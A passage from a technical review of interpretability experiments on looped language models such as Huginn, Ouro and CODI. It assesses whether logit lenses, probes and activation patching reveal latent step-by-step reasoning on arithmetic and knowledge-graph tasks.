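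Experiments on untrained 12-layer models gave similar results. Input injection made the loop stable under most ways of normalising the state, and every version without it was unstable. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with injection, so the lack of injection may not be the only cause of its drift.

Cyclic fixed points help explain the swings in Lu and colleagues' plots. A loop that has settled completely would still produce a rank that rises after every R4 and falls again after R1, so this pattern doesn't mean that the model keeps losing and recovering its answer. But the theory doesn't predict which block a given lens will fail on. Convergence also can't create the mismatch, since the logit lens already gives unrelated words after R4 at iteration 1. The way each block's weights change the state, and the kind of input the next part of the model requires, must matter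 from the first iteration.

### Stages within an iteration

Layers at different depths of an ordinary transformer tend to do different jobs. Blayney and colleagues draw on earlier work that divides these jobs into three stages. Early layers mix information between token positions, middle layers form states that are especially useful for classifying the text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. In many looped models, this sequence repeats within every iteration.

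The team used the logit lens to track the last stage on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions. They appended each option to the question and decoded the states after every layer application. They then added up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and took the option with the highest total as the model's choice. Accuracy generally rose towards the end of each iteration.

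In Ouro's later iterations, the accuracy curve is U-shaped. Each of these iterations starts from the previous iteration's final state, which is in a form the output head can decode. The first layers move the state out of that form, so accuracy falls, and the final layers bring it back. Blayney and colleagues call this repeated "detokenization". A researcher who compared the end of iteration 2 with the middle of iteration 3 might conclude that Ouro had lost the answer, although the reading is accurate again by the end of iteration 3.

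A count of neurons supports this account. Some neurons mainly raise or lower the scores of particular groups of tokens. Ouro has such neurons inside its loop, so it must undo their effect before it can compute further. Models with a coda tend to have them in the coda, which runs only once.

The effect can be large even one layer from the end. Wang and Reid applied the output head to Ouro-2.6B's state just before the last layer of its last iteration, and the top token matched the model's final prediction only 71 per cent of the time.

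The developers of Ouro-2.6B built it by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller version partway through training. Blayney and colleagues found that the first and second halves of its 48-layer loop each resemble a complete ordinary model in how their attention spreads across the text. One iteration may therefore contain two rounds of similar processing, and a single reading at the end would show only their combined result.

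Huginn does not share these stages. The team measured how widely attention spreads at each layer of a looped model and compared the results with those from an ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for the converted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn. They attribute this to Huginn's frequent normalisation, which prevents the very large activations that seem to drive the stages in other models. When they removed the source of those activations from the converted Llama, it also stopped resembling an ordinary model. A rule such as "the last layers of an iteration are the most readable" may therefore hold for other looped models but not for Huginn.

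### The conflict over R4

Wang and Reid found nearly the opposite for R4. They also applied the logit lens to Huginn at 16 iterations, and measured the probability it gave to the token the model produced next. From about the fourth iteration on, this probability averaged between 0.02 and 0.045 throughout the loop. Within each iteration, it peaked at R4, the last looped block.

| | Lu and colleagues | Wang and Reid |
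|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 arithmetic questions | 8 chat prompts, replies of up to 128 tokens |
| Positions | last position of the prompt | average over many positions |
| Iterations | 16 | 16 |
| Measure | average rank, and share of numbers in the top five | average probability, counted as zero outside the top eight |
| Formula for the lens | RMSNorm(s) × W | unembed(h) |
| Reading after R4 | worst of the four blocks | best of the four blocks |

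The peak probability of 0.045 is still low, so Wang and Reid do not find R4 easy to read. But the two papers disagree about more than the order of the blocks. Wang and Reid found that the top token matched the model's next token at 15 to 25 per cent of positions at every depth in this part of the loop, while Lu and colleagues found almost no numbers in the top five tokens after R4, on questions where the next token should begin a number.

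The difference between the two measures could explain part of the conflict. Suppose that in 100 readings after R4, the correct token has a probability of 0.9 in five cases and a rank of 10,000 in the other 95. Its average probability is 0.045 and its average rank is about 9,500. If the correct token always has a rank of 10 after R3, its average rank is 10, but its average probability counts as zero because it never enters the top eight. R4 can therefore have the higher average probability while R3 has the better average rank.

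This probably isn't the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues' second measure, the share of numbers in the top five, is fairly close to a top-eight probability. If almost no numbers reach the top five after R4, Wang and Reid's measure would probably also be very low there on the same arithmetic questions. The prompts, the positions or how each team recorded and decoded the states must then make some difference.

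The choice of position could matter a lot. Lu and colleagues read only the position where the model has to produce an answer. An average over the positions in a chat reply also includes many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the rest of a familiar phrase. R4's states might work with the output head for those tokens but not for the result of a calculation. Neither paper separates its results in a way that would test this.

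Normalisation is another open question. Huginn has an extra normalisation step after R4, at the end of each iteration, but not after the other three blocks. Its learned weights can change the ranking of the tokens. In the toy model from the previous section, a state of (1.0, 1.2) reads as "7", but weights of 1.5 and 1.0 would turn it into (1.5, 1.2), which reads as "6". Lu and colleagues' formula includes one normalisation, while Wang and Reid write only "unembed". Neither paper specifies whether its R4 reading starts from the state before or after the extra step.

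The layer numbers also need checking. Wang and Reid report that the probability jumps to 0.47 at layer 66, which they call the final coda state. But they count from zero, so Huginn's 68 layer applications should end at 67, and 66 should be the first of the two coda layers. This may just be a slip in the wording, but a shift of one layer would matter in a dispute over neighbouring blocks.

The published descriptions do not show which of these differences is responsible. An experiment could test this by running both measures on both sets of prompts and recording R4's state before and after the extra normalisation. Until then, the claim that R4 is unreadable through the logit lens is well supported only for the answer position in short arithmetic problems.

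### Comparing the same block across iterations

A lens that works after one block may fail after the next, so researchers need to validate it for each block they read. When Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results, they used the logit lens only after R3 and the coda lens only after R4, because those readings agreed best with the model's final prediction.

That choice makes sense for following the final answer, but it could hide an intermediate one. Suppose R2 holds the 6 on the way from 2 × 3 + 1 to 7. A lens that reads R2 perfectly would show a 6 and fail the test, because the final prediction is 7. A better validation would use content that researchers know from other evidence to be in the state, and check that the lens ranks it above similar tokens that should not be there. Blayney and colleagues fit the lens to the model in a simpler way. Parcae applies a learned linear map between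 its loop and its coda, so they include that map whenever they decode a state from before the coda.

Comparisons across iterations should therefore use one block and one lens. For the question in the table above, the coda lens after R4 ranks "5" first at iteration 8 and "6" first at iteration 16. Because the lens is the same, the states must have changed. Within iteration 16, the logit lens's top token changes from "5" after R3 to "inc" after R4, which may reflect little more than a change of format. Olszowiec and colleagues follow the same rule for eight looped models, reading every iteration at the end of the loop through the model's own output layers.

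This rule makes it harder to order events within one iteration. If the logit lens first shows a 6 after R3 and the coda lens first shows a 7 after R4 in the same iteration, the model may have computed the 6 first, or the 7 may already have been present at R3, where the coda lens reads less well. A delay of several iterations, measured at the same block with the same lens, would be much stronger evidence of a sequence.

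## The search for intermediate results in Huginn's arithmetic

Lu and colleagues' main experiment used arithmetic problems like 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn solves such a problem in steps, a lens applied to the same block after every iteration should show the intermediate result, 6, before the answer, 7. They looked for this order in problems that the model answers correctly and found no clear sign of it. This result is evidence against a latent chain of thought only to the extent that the lens would have revealed one.

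### Sixty-seven questions

The questions came from the same set of 2,000 three-number problems, and the model again ran for 16 iterations with a prompt to give only the final answer. This time the four solved examples all had one-digit answers, such as 7 for (5 + 1) + 1.

The team kept only questions that met three conditions:

- Huginn answered correctly.
- The intermediate and final results were both single tokens, which excludes two-digit and negative numbers.
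- The two results differed, because identical tokens have identical ranks.

About 380 of the 2,000 questions met the first condition, and 67 of those also met the other two.

Keeping only correct answers excludes failed calculations, which may have no intermediate result to find. But it also favours easy questions, including some whose answers the model may have recalled or guessed. The answers in the four solved examples are 7, 6, 7 and 5, so a model that tended to repeat one of these would get some questions right without calculating anything.

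At each iteration, the team read R3 with the logit lens and R4 with the coda lens. They recorded the ranks of the intermediate result, the final result and the word "the", which served as an unrelated control, and averaged each over the 67 questions. These invented ranks show what a latent chain of thought might look like for 2 × 3 + 1:

| Iteration | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "6" | 900 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
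| Rank of "7" | 1,000 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of "the" | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

### How the ranks moved

In the real data, both digits moved up the ranking quickly in the early iterations, and the final result did not rise later than the intermediate one. Lu and colleagues also plotted the remaining blocks and saw no latent chain of thought there. Those plots include R1 and R2 under the logit lens, which can decode digits from these blocks, so the negative result is probably not due only to the choice of R3 and R4.

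Their description of the main plot is puzzling, though, because they write that the final result "consistently" has the better rank, but also that the two results swap places around iteration 6 "for most examples". They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, and leave the question to future work.

Both statements can be true if one is about the average and the other is about individual questions. Suppose that at some iteration the intermediate result has rank 2 and the final result has rank 5 in 60 of the 67 questions. In the other seven, the intermediate result has rank 2,000 and the final result has rank 20. The intermediate result is ahead in 90 per cent of the questions, but its average rank is about 211, against about 7 for the final result.

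The direction of the swap matters, but the description doesn't specify it. At the last iteration, the coda lens after R4 gives the model's own prediction. All 67 predictions are correct, so the final result must finish at rank 1. If the two digits swap places only once, the intermediate result must have been ahead until about iteration 6, which is the order expected from a latent chain of thought. If the final result leads from the start, there must be two swaps, with the intermediate 6 briefly overtaking the final 7 before the 7 retakes the lead. The team's suggestion about re-evaluation fits the second pattern better.

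With the logit lens after R3, an intermediate result could rise above the final result in the ranking and stay there, because this lens often ranks another digit above the one the model goes on to predict.

A count would be more informative than an average. For each iteration, the team could report in how many of the 67 questions the intermediate result is ahead of the final one. If chance decided which result led in each question, one or the other would lead in 43 or more questions only about 3 per cent of the time. Without such a count, the swap remains unexplained, but it might support the hypothesis that the experiment seems to undermine.

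### Choosing a better control

Comparing the digits with "the" shows very little, because the prompt alone makes a digit likely. By iteration 8, the top five tokens from the coda lens after R4 are all digits for each of the three questions whose readings the team printed. Almost any digit would therefore rise early and rank above "the", whether or not it was related to the sum.

Once the ten digits fill the top ten places, a digit picked at random has an average rank of 5.5. Any trace of the calculation would then have to appear as a difference of a few places among the digits, which is easy to miss next to the early rise they all share.

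For one question in the tables of decoded tokens, the top coda-lens token changes from "5" to "6". The tables don't include the question itself, so a reader can't tell whether the 5 is an intermediate result. If the question was (4 + 1) + 1, a calculation in steps would produce this change. If it was (5 − 2) + 3, the 5 could be a copy from the prompt, and in another question it could be a wrong guess.

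Another digit would make a better control than "the", but most digits are connected to the problem in some way. In 2 × 3 + 1, the digits 1, 2 and 3 may turn up at the last position simply because they appear in the question. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention in ordinary models carries numbers from the question to the final position, though mostly only one number. A 4 could come from adding 3 + 1 first, a 5 from adding 2 + 3, and an 8 from multiplying 2 by 3 + 1. That leaves 0 and 9, which may rank low simply because they are less common answers.

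Comparing the same digit across questions avoids this problem. Both 2 × 3 + 1 and (9 − 4) + 2 equal 7, but only the first has 6 as its intermediate result. If "6" ranks higher in the first question, and the same pattern holds across many such pairs, neither a general tendency to rank "6" highly nor the final answer can explain the difference.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) proposes a stricter test that changes the operation but keeps the numbers. The intermediate result is 7 in (5 + 2) − 1 and 3 in (5 − 2) − 1. Copies of the 5 and the 2 are present in both cases, so they can't explain why a state would match 7 in one and 3 in the other.

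When Shalev Merin applied this test to Ouro-1.4B, the state followed the operation, but weakly. The effect made up less than 1 per cent of the variation that remained after removing the copied numbers and the answer. Replacing that part of the state with the matching part from another problem changed the answer in 4 per cent of pairs, against 0.3 per cent for a random part, which left it unresolved whether the model uses the value. The test also couldn't distinguish the intermediate result from the answer with the last operation undone, since in (5 + 2) − 1, for example, both are 7.

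### What the null result assumes

To get from "the ranks did not appear in order" to "Huginn does not reason in steps", one has to assume that a model reasoning in steps would have produced the expected curves. That requires at least four things:

1. The loop stores the 6 in a direction that the output head scores as "6".
2. It does so at the last token position.
3. The 6 and the 7 appear at different iterations.
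4. They appear in the same order in nearly all the questions.

The final answer has to satisfy the condition about direction by the end, because the output head must turn it into a word. The 6 only has to be usable by the layers that add the 1, and those layers can use any coordinates learned in training. In their small looped models, Sesodia and colleagues avoided assuming that intermediate values satisfy the condition by training a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each value.

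Even a trained probe can miss a number that is certainly there. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between the copies at the last position must come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe trained on the differences between copies identified the digit 92 to 97 per cent of the time. A probe given one prompt at a time identified it 15 to 23 per cent of the time, where chance is 10 per cent. More training questions improved its accuracy, but to no more than 52 per cent in any of the four models.

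This result applies less directly to Huginn's sums, which are closer to bare additions than to word problems. When the prompts were bare additions that differed only in their numbers, the ordinary probe read both numbers 96 to 100 per cent of the time. If Huginn's questions behave the same way, a probe trained on its states should find a stored 6 fairly easily. A failure to find it would be much better evidence that the 6 is absent than a failure of the logit lens, whose directions are fixed. Nobody seems to have published this experiment on the 67 questions.

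There is better support for reading the last position. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of Llama-3-8B is needed for sums such as A + B + C:

1. For nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced the state at each position with an average over many other sums that had the same token there. No position could combine its number with the others at this stage.
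2. For the next two layers, they let the last position attend to all the others, while the other positions could attend only to themselves and the start of the text.
3. For the remaining layers, they applied the same restriction to the last position.

This reduced model still solved 99.5 per cent of the A + B + C sums that the full model solved. No earlier position could have computed A + B and passed it on, so all the adding must have happened at the end. Shalev Merin reached a compatible result with pairs of linked equations, such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b. Replacing the states at every position between the end of the first equation and the answer almost never transferred the value of b, but replacing the state at one of the original numbers changed the answer 88 to 90 per cent of the time.

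The evidence from Llama is limited because the reduced model failed almost completely on word problems and short Python programs, and its three-number sums used only addition and subtraction. Huginn could also behave differently from an ordinary model, since its loop gives every position many chances to calculate something before the last position uses it.

The Llama experiment also raises the possibility that Huginn never computes the 6. In Llama, the last position receives all three numbers within two layers. It might then add two of them before adding the third, or combine all three at once. Mamidanna and colleagues lean towards the second view because they found no sign that the model completes one step in early layers and the next in later ones. If Huginn also combines all three numbers at once, the null result is correct because there is no intermediate sum to detect.

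The assumption about timing looks weaker. Each iteration of Huginn runs four layers, and each curve in the main plot shows the state after only one layer. If the model multiplies in layer R1 and adds in layer R3, both results appear in the same reading. Wang and Reid found with a fitted lens that Huginn's answers to some easy factual riddles are readable by iteration 2 or 3 and in every later one, because the loop keeps recomputing them from the prompt. If arithmetic works similarly, the 6 and the 7 might both be present in almost every iteration, and their order would be visible only in the first few, if at all.

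Lu and colleagues take the intermediate result to be the value of the expression in brackets, but a model can sometimes reach the same answer without computing that value. It can solve (5 + 1) + 1 by first adding 1 + 1 to get 2, or (2 + 5) − 1 by first subtracting 1 from 5 to get 4. The team would then be tracking a 6 or a 7 that the model never computes. It would be better to keep only problems such as (2 + 1) × 3, where doing the brackets first is the most direct method.

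Averaging over questions that may take different numbers of iterations can't by itself hide an ordered chain. Suppose the intermediate result always reaches a given rank one iteration before the final result, at iterations 2 and 3 in one question and 6 and 7 in another. Averaging makes both curves slope more gently, but the final result's curve still trails the intermediate result's by one iteration. A mixture of methods is more likely to hide the chain. If the model calculates half the answers in steps and recalls the rest, the recalled answers can rise early enough to cancel the delay in the average.

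Suppose that Huginn has a latent chain of thought, and that each of the four conditions independently has a 70 per cent chance of holding. The expected curves would then appear only 24 per cent of the time. Someone who began with even odds on a latent chain of thought, and who was sure that the curves never appear without one, should lower the probability from 50 to about 43 per cent after this null result. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. The experiment is good evidence against a chain that produces one readable digit after another, but weak evidence against less orderly kinds.

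Lu and colleagues accept much of this, writing that latent reasoning may be "more subtle or distributed than our employed tools can detect". They recommend activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. For 2 × 3 + 1, a researcher could patch in a state from 2 × 4 + 1 at various iterations and see which patches change the answer from 7 to 9. If patching only the intermediate value changed the answer this way, it would be far stronger evidence of latent reasoning than any ranking of tokens.

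### More iterations on GSM8K

The team also checked the model's scores for indirect signs of latent reasoning. If each iteration can carry out another step, more iterations should help on problems that need several steps. They tested Huginn on GSM8K with a prompt that included eight solved examples and again allowed the model to give only the final answer.

For comparison, *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same model's scores on the same test in ordinary generation. These scores are close to Huginn's usual results with written reasoning, so the model presumably wrote out its steps. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

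| Iterations | Answer only (Lu and colleagues) | Ordinary generation (*Late Entry in Looped Language Models*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | not reported |
| 8 | 4.47 | 26.7 |
| 16 | 4.78 | 38.2 |
| 32 | 4.93 | 39.1 |
| 64 | 4.70 | 39.7 |
| 128 | 4.93 | not reported |
| 256 | 4.62 | not reported |

The test has 1,319 questions, so the rise from 3.11 to 4.93 per cent is an increase from 41 correct answers to 65. From 8 iterations upwards, the scores differ by at most six questions, which is too few to mean much. Lu and colleagues list much higher scores with written reasoning, 24.87 per cent under strict matching of the answer format and 38.13 per cent under flexible matching. They conclude that any latent reasoning in the loop can't replace written reasoning.

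That conclusion is sound for performance. Going from 8 to 16 iterations adds 11.5 points in ordinary generation but only 0.3 points when the model must answer immediately. The extra iterations seem to help with each written step rather than link several steps together.

However, the comparison involves different amounts of computation. A written solution of 100 tokens at 16 iterations gets 1,600 passes through the loop, and each token adds new input for later passes. A single answer token gets at most 256 passes in these tests. Running the loop longer doesn't make up the difference if its state has already settled. Blayney and colleagues found that on GSM8K problems Huginn's states usually settle, so the scores should level off whichever account of the loop is right.

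Accuracy alone is even weaker evidence about the mechanism. A model that reasons in hidden steps but gets each one right only half the time would solve about 6 per cent of four-step problems, which is close to Huginn's score. A model can also improve with more iterations without taking more reasoning steps. Shalev Merin found that Ouro-1.4B's score for direct answers on GSM8K rises from 6.5 per cent after one iteration to 23 per cent after four. Almost all of the gain comes at the second iteration, which also improves results on tests with no arithmetic. Better general predictions could therefore account for much of the rise.

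Huginn's failures on GSM8K also do not show how it solves the 67 questions in the rank test. Those questions are two-operation sums that Huginn gets right, while most GSM8K problems need several operations and a correct reading of a story.

### A digit corrected at iteration 23

In a short project, von Busch (2026) reported answers that change from wrong to right as the loop runs. These seem at first to be what the rank test missed, though von Busch did not repeat the 67-question test.

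In the clearest example from von Busch's write-up, the prompt asks for 732 + 359 after one solved example, 123 + 345 = 468. Huginn writes the correct answer, 1091, one digit at a time, using 32 iterations per digit. For the third digit, the coda lens after R4 ranks "0" first at iteration 22 and "9" first at iteration 23. The probability of "9" then keeps rising until the last iteration. With only 16 iterations, the model would have written "0" instead.

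The earlier answer, 0, isn't an intermediate result, because it has no role in the usual written method. In that method, the last column gives 2 + 9 = 11, so 1 is carried. The middle column gives 3 + 5 = 8, and the carried 1 makes it 9. The intermediate results for this digit are therefore the 8 and the carried 1. If the lens had shown "8" and then "9", the model might have been adding the carry. The 0 may be a repeat of the 0 that the model has just written, or a guess that the answer is a round number.

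The change at iteration 23 shows that the model settled on this digit late, which fits the refinement account well. It also fits a calculation in steps, if the 8 and the carry were present in a form the lens can't decode. The sum seems to need some hidden calculation, because Huginn writes from left to right and must account for the carry from the last column before it writes the last digit. But the readings don't show how it does this.

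Von Busch's other examples are similar. In one, the prompt states that each dog is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, then asks whether Elf the dog is herbivorous. The probability of "False" grows over 16 iterations. An intermediate result would be "carnivore", but the growing probability of "False" doesn't show whether the model computed it. In the bakery problem, the coda lens decoded the token "adding", which comes closer to describing a step. But "adding" names the operation rather than a quantity that a later step could use, and the words "How many total?" in the prompt may be enough to suggest it.

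Sums with a carry could provide a sharper test. In 732 + 351 = 1083, the middle column gives 3 + 5 = 8 and nothing is carried into it, so the third digit stays 8. A carry would make it 9. A researcher could run many pairs of sums with and without a carry, and check whether those with a carry pass through "8" on the way to "9" more often than through other wrong digits. If they do, the researcher could copy the state from just before the change into the matching sum without a carry and see whether its third digit changes from 8 to 9.

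## What the lens shows when the intermediate steps are known

Lu and colleagues' null result on Huginn would be more informative if the same kind of lens reliably found intermediate steps in models that do take them. *Beyond the Training Horizon* provides such a comparison. Its small looped models learned tasks whose intermediate states are all known, though the training loss applied only to the final answer.

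### One chain in two models

The main task is to follow links in a knowledge graph, a fixed set of entities joined by named relations. For example, Ada's mentor might be Ben, Ben's neighbour Cleo, and Cleo's doctor Dev. The prompt would then be "Ada, mentor, neighbour, doctor", and the answer would be Dev. The prompt doesn't state the links, so the model must learn them in training. The actual graphs have 100 entities, each with its own token, and no relation leads from two entities to the same one.

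The team compared two designs. Both loop three layers, have 256-dimensional hidden states and were trained on chains of up to 11 relations. The re-read model adds the prompt back at every iteration, much as Huginn does. It runs one iteration for each token of the chain and answers at a marker at the end. The carry model receives the prompt only once, like Ouro. In training, it ran for a random number of iterations between two and eight, regardless of the chain's length. It answers at a blank position after the prompt.

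After each iteration, the team applied the logit lens to every position. Neither model has a coda, so this is the same operation that produces the model's answer. For the invented chain, their findings correspond to these readings:

| Position | Re-read model | Carry model |
|---|---|---|
| "mentor" | rarely the right entity | Ben |
| "neighbour" | rarely the right entity | Cleo |
| "doctor" | rarely the right entity | Dev |
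| answer position | Ben, then Cleo, then Dev | Dev at the end |

The re-read model keeps the current entity in one place and overwrites it. On 32 chains of 14 relations, three more than in training, the top token at the answer marker was the correct next entity 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy at the neighbouring relation positions was close to zero.

In the carry model, each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it. On 64 chains of 14 relations, the average probability of the correct entity peaked at about 0.95 to 1.00 for the first 11 relations. It still reached 0.90 to 0.92 for the 12th and 13th, which lay beyond the training range. The readable region moved roughly one or two positions towards the end of the prompt per iteration.

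Both models have a latent chain of thought in the sense tested on Huginn, but a researcher who read only the last position, as Lu and colleagues did, would miss the carry model's chain. The answer would seem to appear without intermediate steps, which looks like refinement. The risk of missing a chain this way may be small for Huginn's arithmetic, since Llama and Ouro seem to compute simple sums at the last position. It is larger for tasks in which each word of the prompt requires a separate step.

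The choice of iteration matters too. The team trained two more carry models on graphs with 8 and 12 relations. After 15 iterations, the average probability of the correct entity over the first 13 relation positions was 0.909 in one model and 0.067 in the other. The earlier entities had faded in the second model, yet it gave the right final answer more often, 95.3 per cent of the time against 82.8 per cent for the first. Reading all the positions only at the last iteration would therefore have shown a chain in the less accurate model and almost none in the more accurate one.

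Even in the re-read design, the iteration number does not always match the step number. After the third iteration, the lens shows the third entity in a model trained on the graph task, but only the second state in models of the same design trained on arithmetic and on lookup tables. With this delay accounted for and the first readings excluded, the lens was right 95 to 98 per cent of the time on arithmetic and 100 per cent on lookup tables. A researcher who assumed the same schedule for every task would have scored the arithmetic and lookup-table models as failures.

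### Swapping one state for another

These readings alone don't show that the model computes each entity from the one before. To test this, the team copied states between runs. In the invented graph, one could pause the re-read model when it has reached Cleo, replace the state at the answer marker with the state from a chain that has reached Eve, and let the loop continue. If the model takes the current entity from that state, it should name Eve's doctor.

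On 64 chains of 19 relations, the model's output was the result of applying the relation in the prompt to the transplanted entity in 100 per cent of usable cases at the fifth step, 93.8 per cent at the 11th and 95.2 per cent at the 14th. The model never gave the entity it would have reached without the swap.

For the carry model, the team used 64 queries of 14 relations. Each donor run had a different starting entity but the same relations, so its entities differed at every step. The team replaced the state at one relation position and kept the replacement in place until the loop ended.

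| State replaced at | Result read at | Followed the donor |
|---|---|---|
| relation 5 | relation 6 | 58 of 64 (90.6%) |
| relation 5 | relation 14 | 46 of 64 (71.9%) |
| relation 5 | final answer | 47 of 64 (73.4%) |
| relation 12 | relation 13 | 36 of 64 (56.3%) |

Without a swap, the model answered 85.9 per cent of these queries correctly, so 73.4 per cent is a large effect. In the two additional carry models, the final answer followed the donor only about half the time.

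The swap itself can also lower the probability of the original answer. Donors that had reached the same 12th entity by a different route should have left the 13th unchanged, but its probability fell from 0.745 to 0.344. With a donor that had reached a different 12th entity, it fell to 0.038. A drop in the original answer's probability is therefore weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the model's answer changes to the one entity, out of 100, that the donor's state implies.

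The most important result for anyone using a lens is that a state can stay readable after it stops being useful to the model. The team copied the carry model's state for the second entity in a chain to relation position 5, to see whether the model would apply the sixth relation to it. When they copied the state soon after it had formed, the probability of the resulting entity peaked at 0.650. When they copied it from five iterations later, the peak was only 0.038, although the lens still ranked the correct entity first in 96.9 per cent of cases. Adding one fixed vector, the average difference between new and old states, raised the peak to 0.698.

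The lens gives the same word for a state that the model can use in later steps and for one that it can't. The iteration at which an entity first appears is informative, but the entity's presence over many later iterations is not evidence that the model is still using it.

### Correct answers without every step

On some tasks, the same kinds of model reached the right answer even though the lens showed only part of the chain. One of these tasks is to repeatedly multiply the current number by the next input, add 1, and take the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, so the answer is 42.

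The re-read model learned this task and could handle longer chains than those in training. But its earlier intermediate results were only weakly readable, and the correct ones appeared reliably only near the end. On a lookup-table task, the carry model answered correctly even though many of its intermediate states stayed hard to read throughout the loop.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* offers the explanation that some steps make earlier details irrelevant. If the next input is 10, the numbers 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31. When this input is available in advance, the model needs only the remainder after dividing by 5 and can treat the three numbers as the same. No token in the vocabulary stands for "3, 8, 13 or any other number of that kind", so checking the lens output for 13 will reveal little.

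This can't happen when the divisor is a prime number such as 11 and no input is a multiple of it, because every step then gives different results for different numbers. The re-read model showed nearly the whole chain for 11, but it failed to extend its method to longer chains for the other primes the team tried, so the comparison depends on one successful case.

This explanation is weaker for Huginn's sums. If the last operation is + 1, each intermediate result leads to a different answer, so the model can't confuse a 6 with another number without risking a wrong answer.

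### CODI on problems with known steps

CODI also keeps its reasoning in hidden states, but it loops along the sequence instead of over depth. After reading the prompt, it takes the final hidden state at the last position, passes it through a small network and feeds the result back in as if it were the next token. It does this six times, then writes its answer. Each of the six vectors, called latent thoughts, has its own position, so researchers look for steps across positions rather than across iterations.

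Its training also differs from that of the small looped models. The same weights are trained in two modes, one that writes out a full solution and one that answers after the latent thoughts. An additional loss term pulls the hidden states of the two modes closer together just before the answer.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on the remainder task described above. With two steps, such as 13 and then 42, the logit lens gave the intermediate number an average probability between 0.359 and 0.709 at the six latent thoughts, compared with 0.02 for guessing among 50 numbers. These averages include the early layers, where the number may not have formed yet. At its best, a trained linear probe identified the number almost perfectly, so the lens understated what the states contained.

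With three steps, both intermediate numbers usually appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two did, even in chains of 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts did not reliably produce a longer chain. With a prime divisor such as 41, the lens did not show even the late intermediate results, but the model had mostly failed to learn that task. It scored 8.67 per cent on chains of up to 31 steps, compared with 43.95 per cent for a divisor of 50. The missing steps in the prime case are therefore a sign of failure and provide little evidence about hidden reasoning.

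Liang and Pan also swapped states between pairs of two-step problems that had the same last input but different intermediate numbers. Swapping at the first latent thought produced the other problem's answer 80.1 per cent of the time, and swapping at the second did so 71.5 per cent of the time. By the fifth, the rate was 0.5 per cent, although the intermediate number was still readable there with the lens.

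This resembles the carry model's old states but may have another cause. Replacing the fifth thought leaves the correct number in the earlier ones, where the answer position can still read it. When the team blocked every latent thought except one, the fourth alone was enough for 80 per cent of the answers and the fifth for 47 per cent. The later copies were therefore partly usable, even though they were not normally needed.

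### CODI on word problems

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) studied a larger CODI model, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama. In one problem, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24.

The logit lens showed the 8 at the third latent vector and the 16 at the fifth. The same two vectors gave the intermediate results a high probability across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, including problems the model got wrong. The final answer did not appear in any of the six vectors. Cywinski and colleagues explain that the written solutions used in training also left out the last step.

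Swapping latent vectors supported the lens readings. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate result did not affect accuracy, while an average from problems with a different result lowered it. The team then removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the prompt, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the intact prompt. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. The vectors therefore contributed mainly the two intermediate results, though much of the model's performance still depended on reading the prompt directly.

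A 2026 LessWrong experiment applied tuned lenses to the same model and got a different reading of the recruitment problem. The logit lens again showed 8 and 16. A tuned lens trained on 500 GSM8K samples also showed 10 at latent vectors 1, 3 and 5, and the write-up calls 10 the final answer. But the correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of 3, 5 and 2.

If the model answered 10, the tuned lens may have predicted the output early. It may also have detected a real shortcut that the logit lens missed, since Cywinski and colleagues saw signs that the model partly works out the answer while reading the prompt. Only a swap could distinguish these explanations. The write-up also reports that, over many problems, tuned lenses detected final answers most often at vectors 2 and 4. It mentions a vector 0, so these may be the third and fifth vectors, where the logit lens finds intermediate results. The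 tuned-lens readings are too uncertain to overturn the logit-lens result.

A few templates with two intermediate results each are a narrow test. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used a large set of grade-school problems and checked whether the top ten tokens at each latent thought contained every step of a known solution in a possible order. When CODI answered correctly, they found a complete solution 65 to 71 per cent of the time if the inputs to each step could come from the question, but only 8 to 17 per cent of the time if the inputs also had to appear in the latent thoughts. CODI seems to store the results of steps and take the other numbers from the prompt.

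The study also has the kind of control that the Huginn experiment lacked. The search found solutions of the same length from other problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, even when it could use the best of five. When the models answered wrongly, the search still found a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of cases, usually alongside a wrong one that ranked higher.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked each step without knowing the solution in advance by changing one number in the question and testing whether the decoded result changed to match. They made three changes for each step. The method worked best on a small version of Coconut, a similar model whose training gradually replaced written steps with latent thoughts. They could confirm a full chain for 93 per cent of that model's correct answers when at least one of the three changes had to succeed for each step, and for 67 per cent when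 all three did.

However, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that arithmetic can also be decoded from control models that lack the recurrence or staged training credited with producing it. The decoded patterns did not always affect the models' behaviour. Decoding a number from a latent thought is therefore weak evidence that the latent-thought design produced the reasoning. The swaps on CODI are better evidence that particular vectors matter, but they don't show that an ordinary model would have reasoned differently.

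### From small models to Huginn and Ouro

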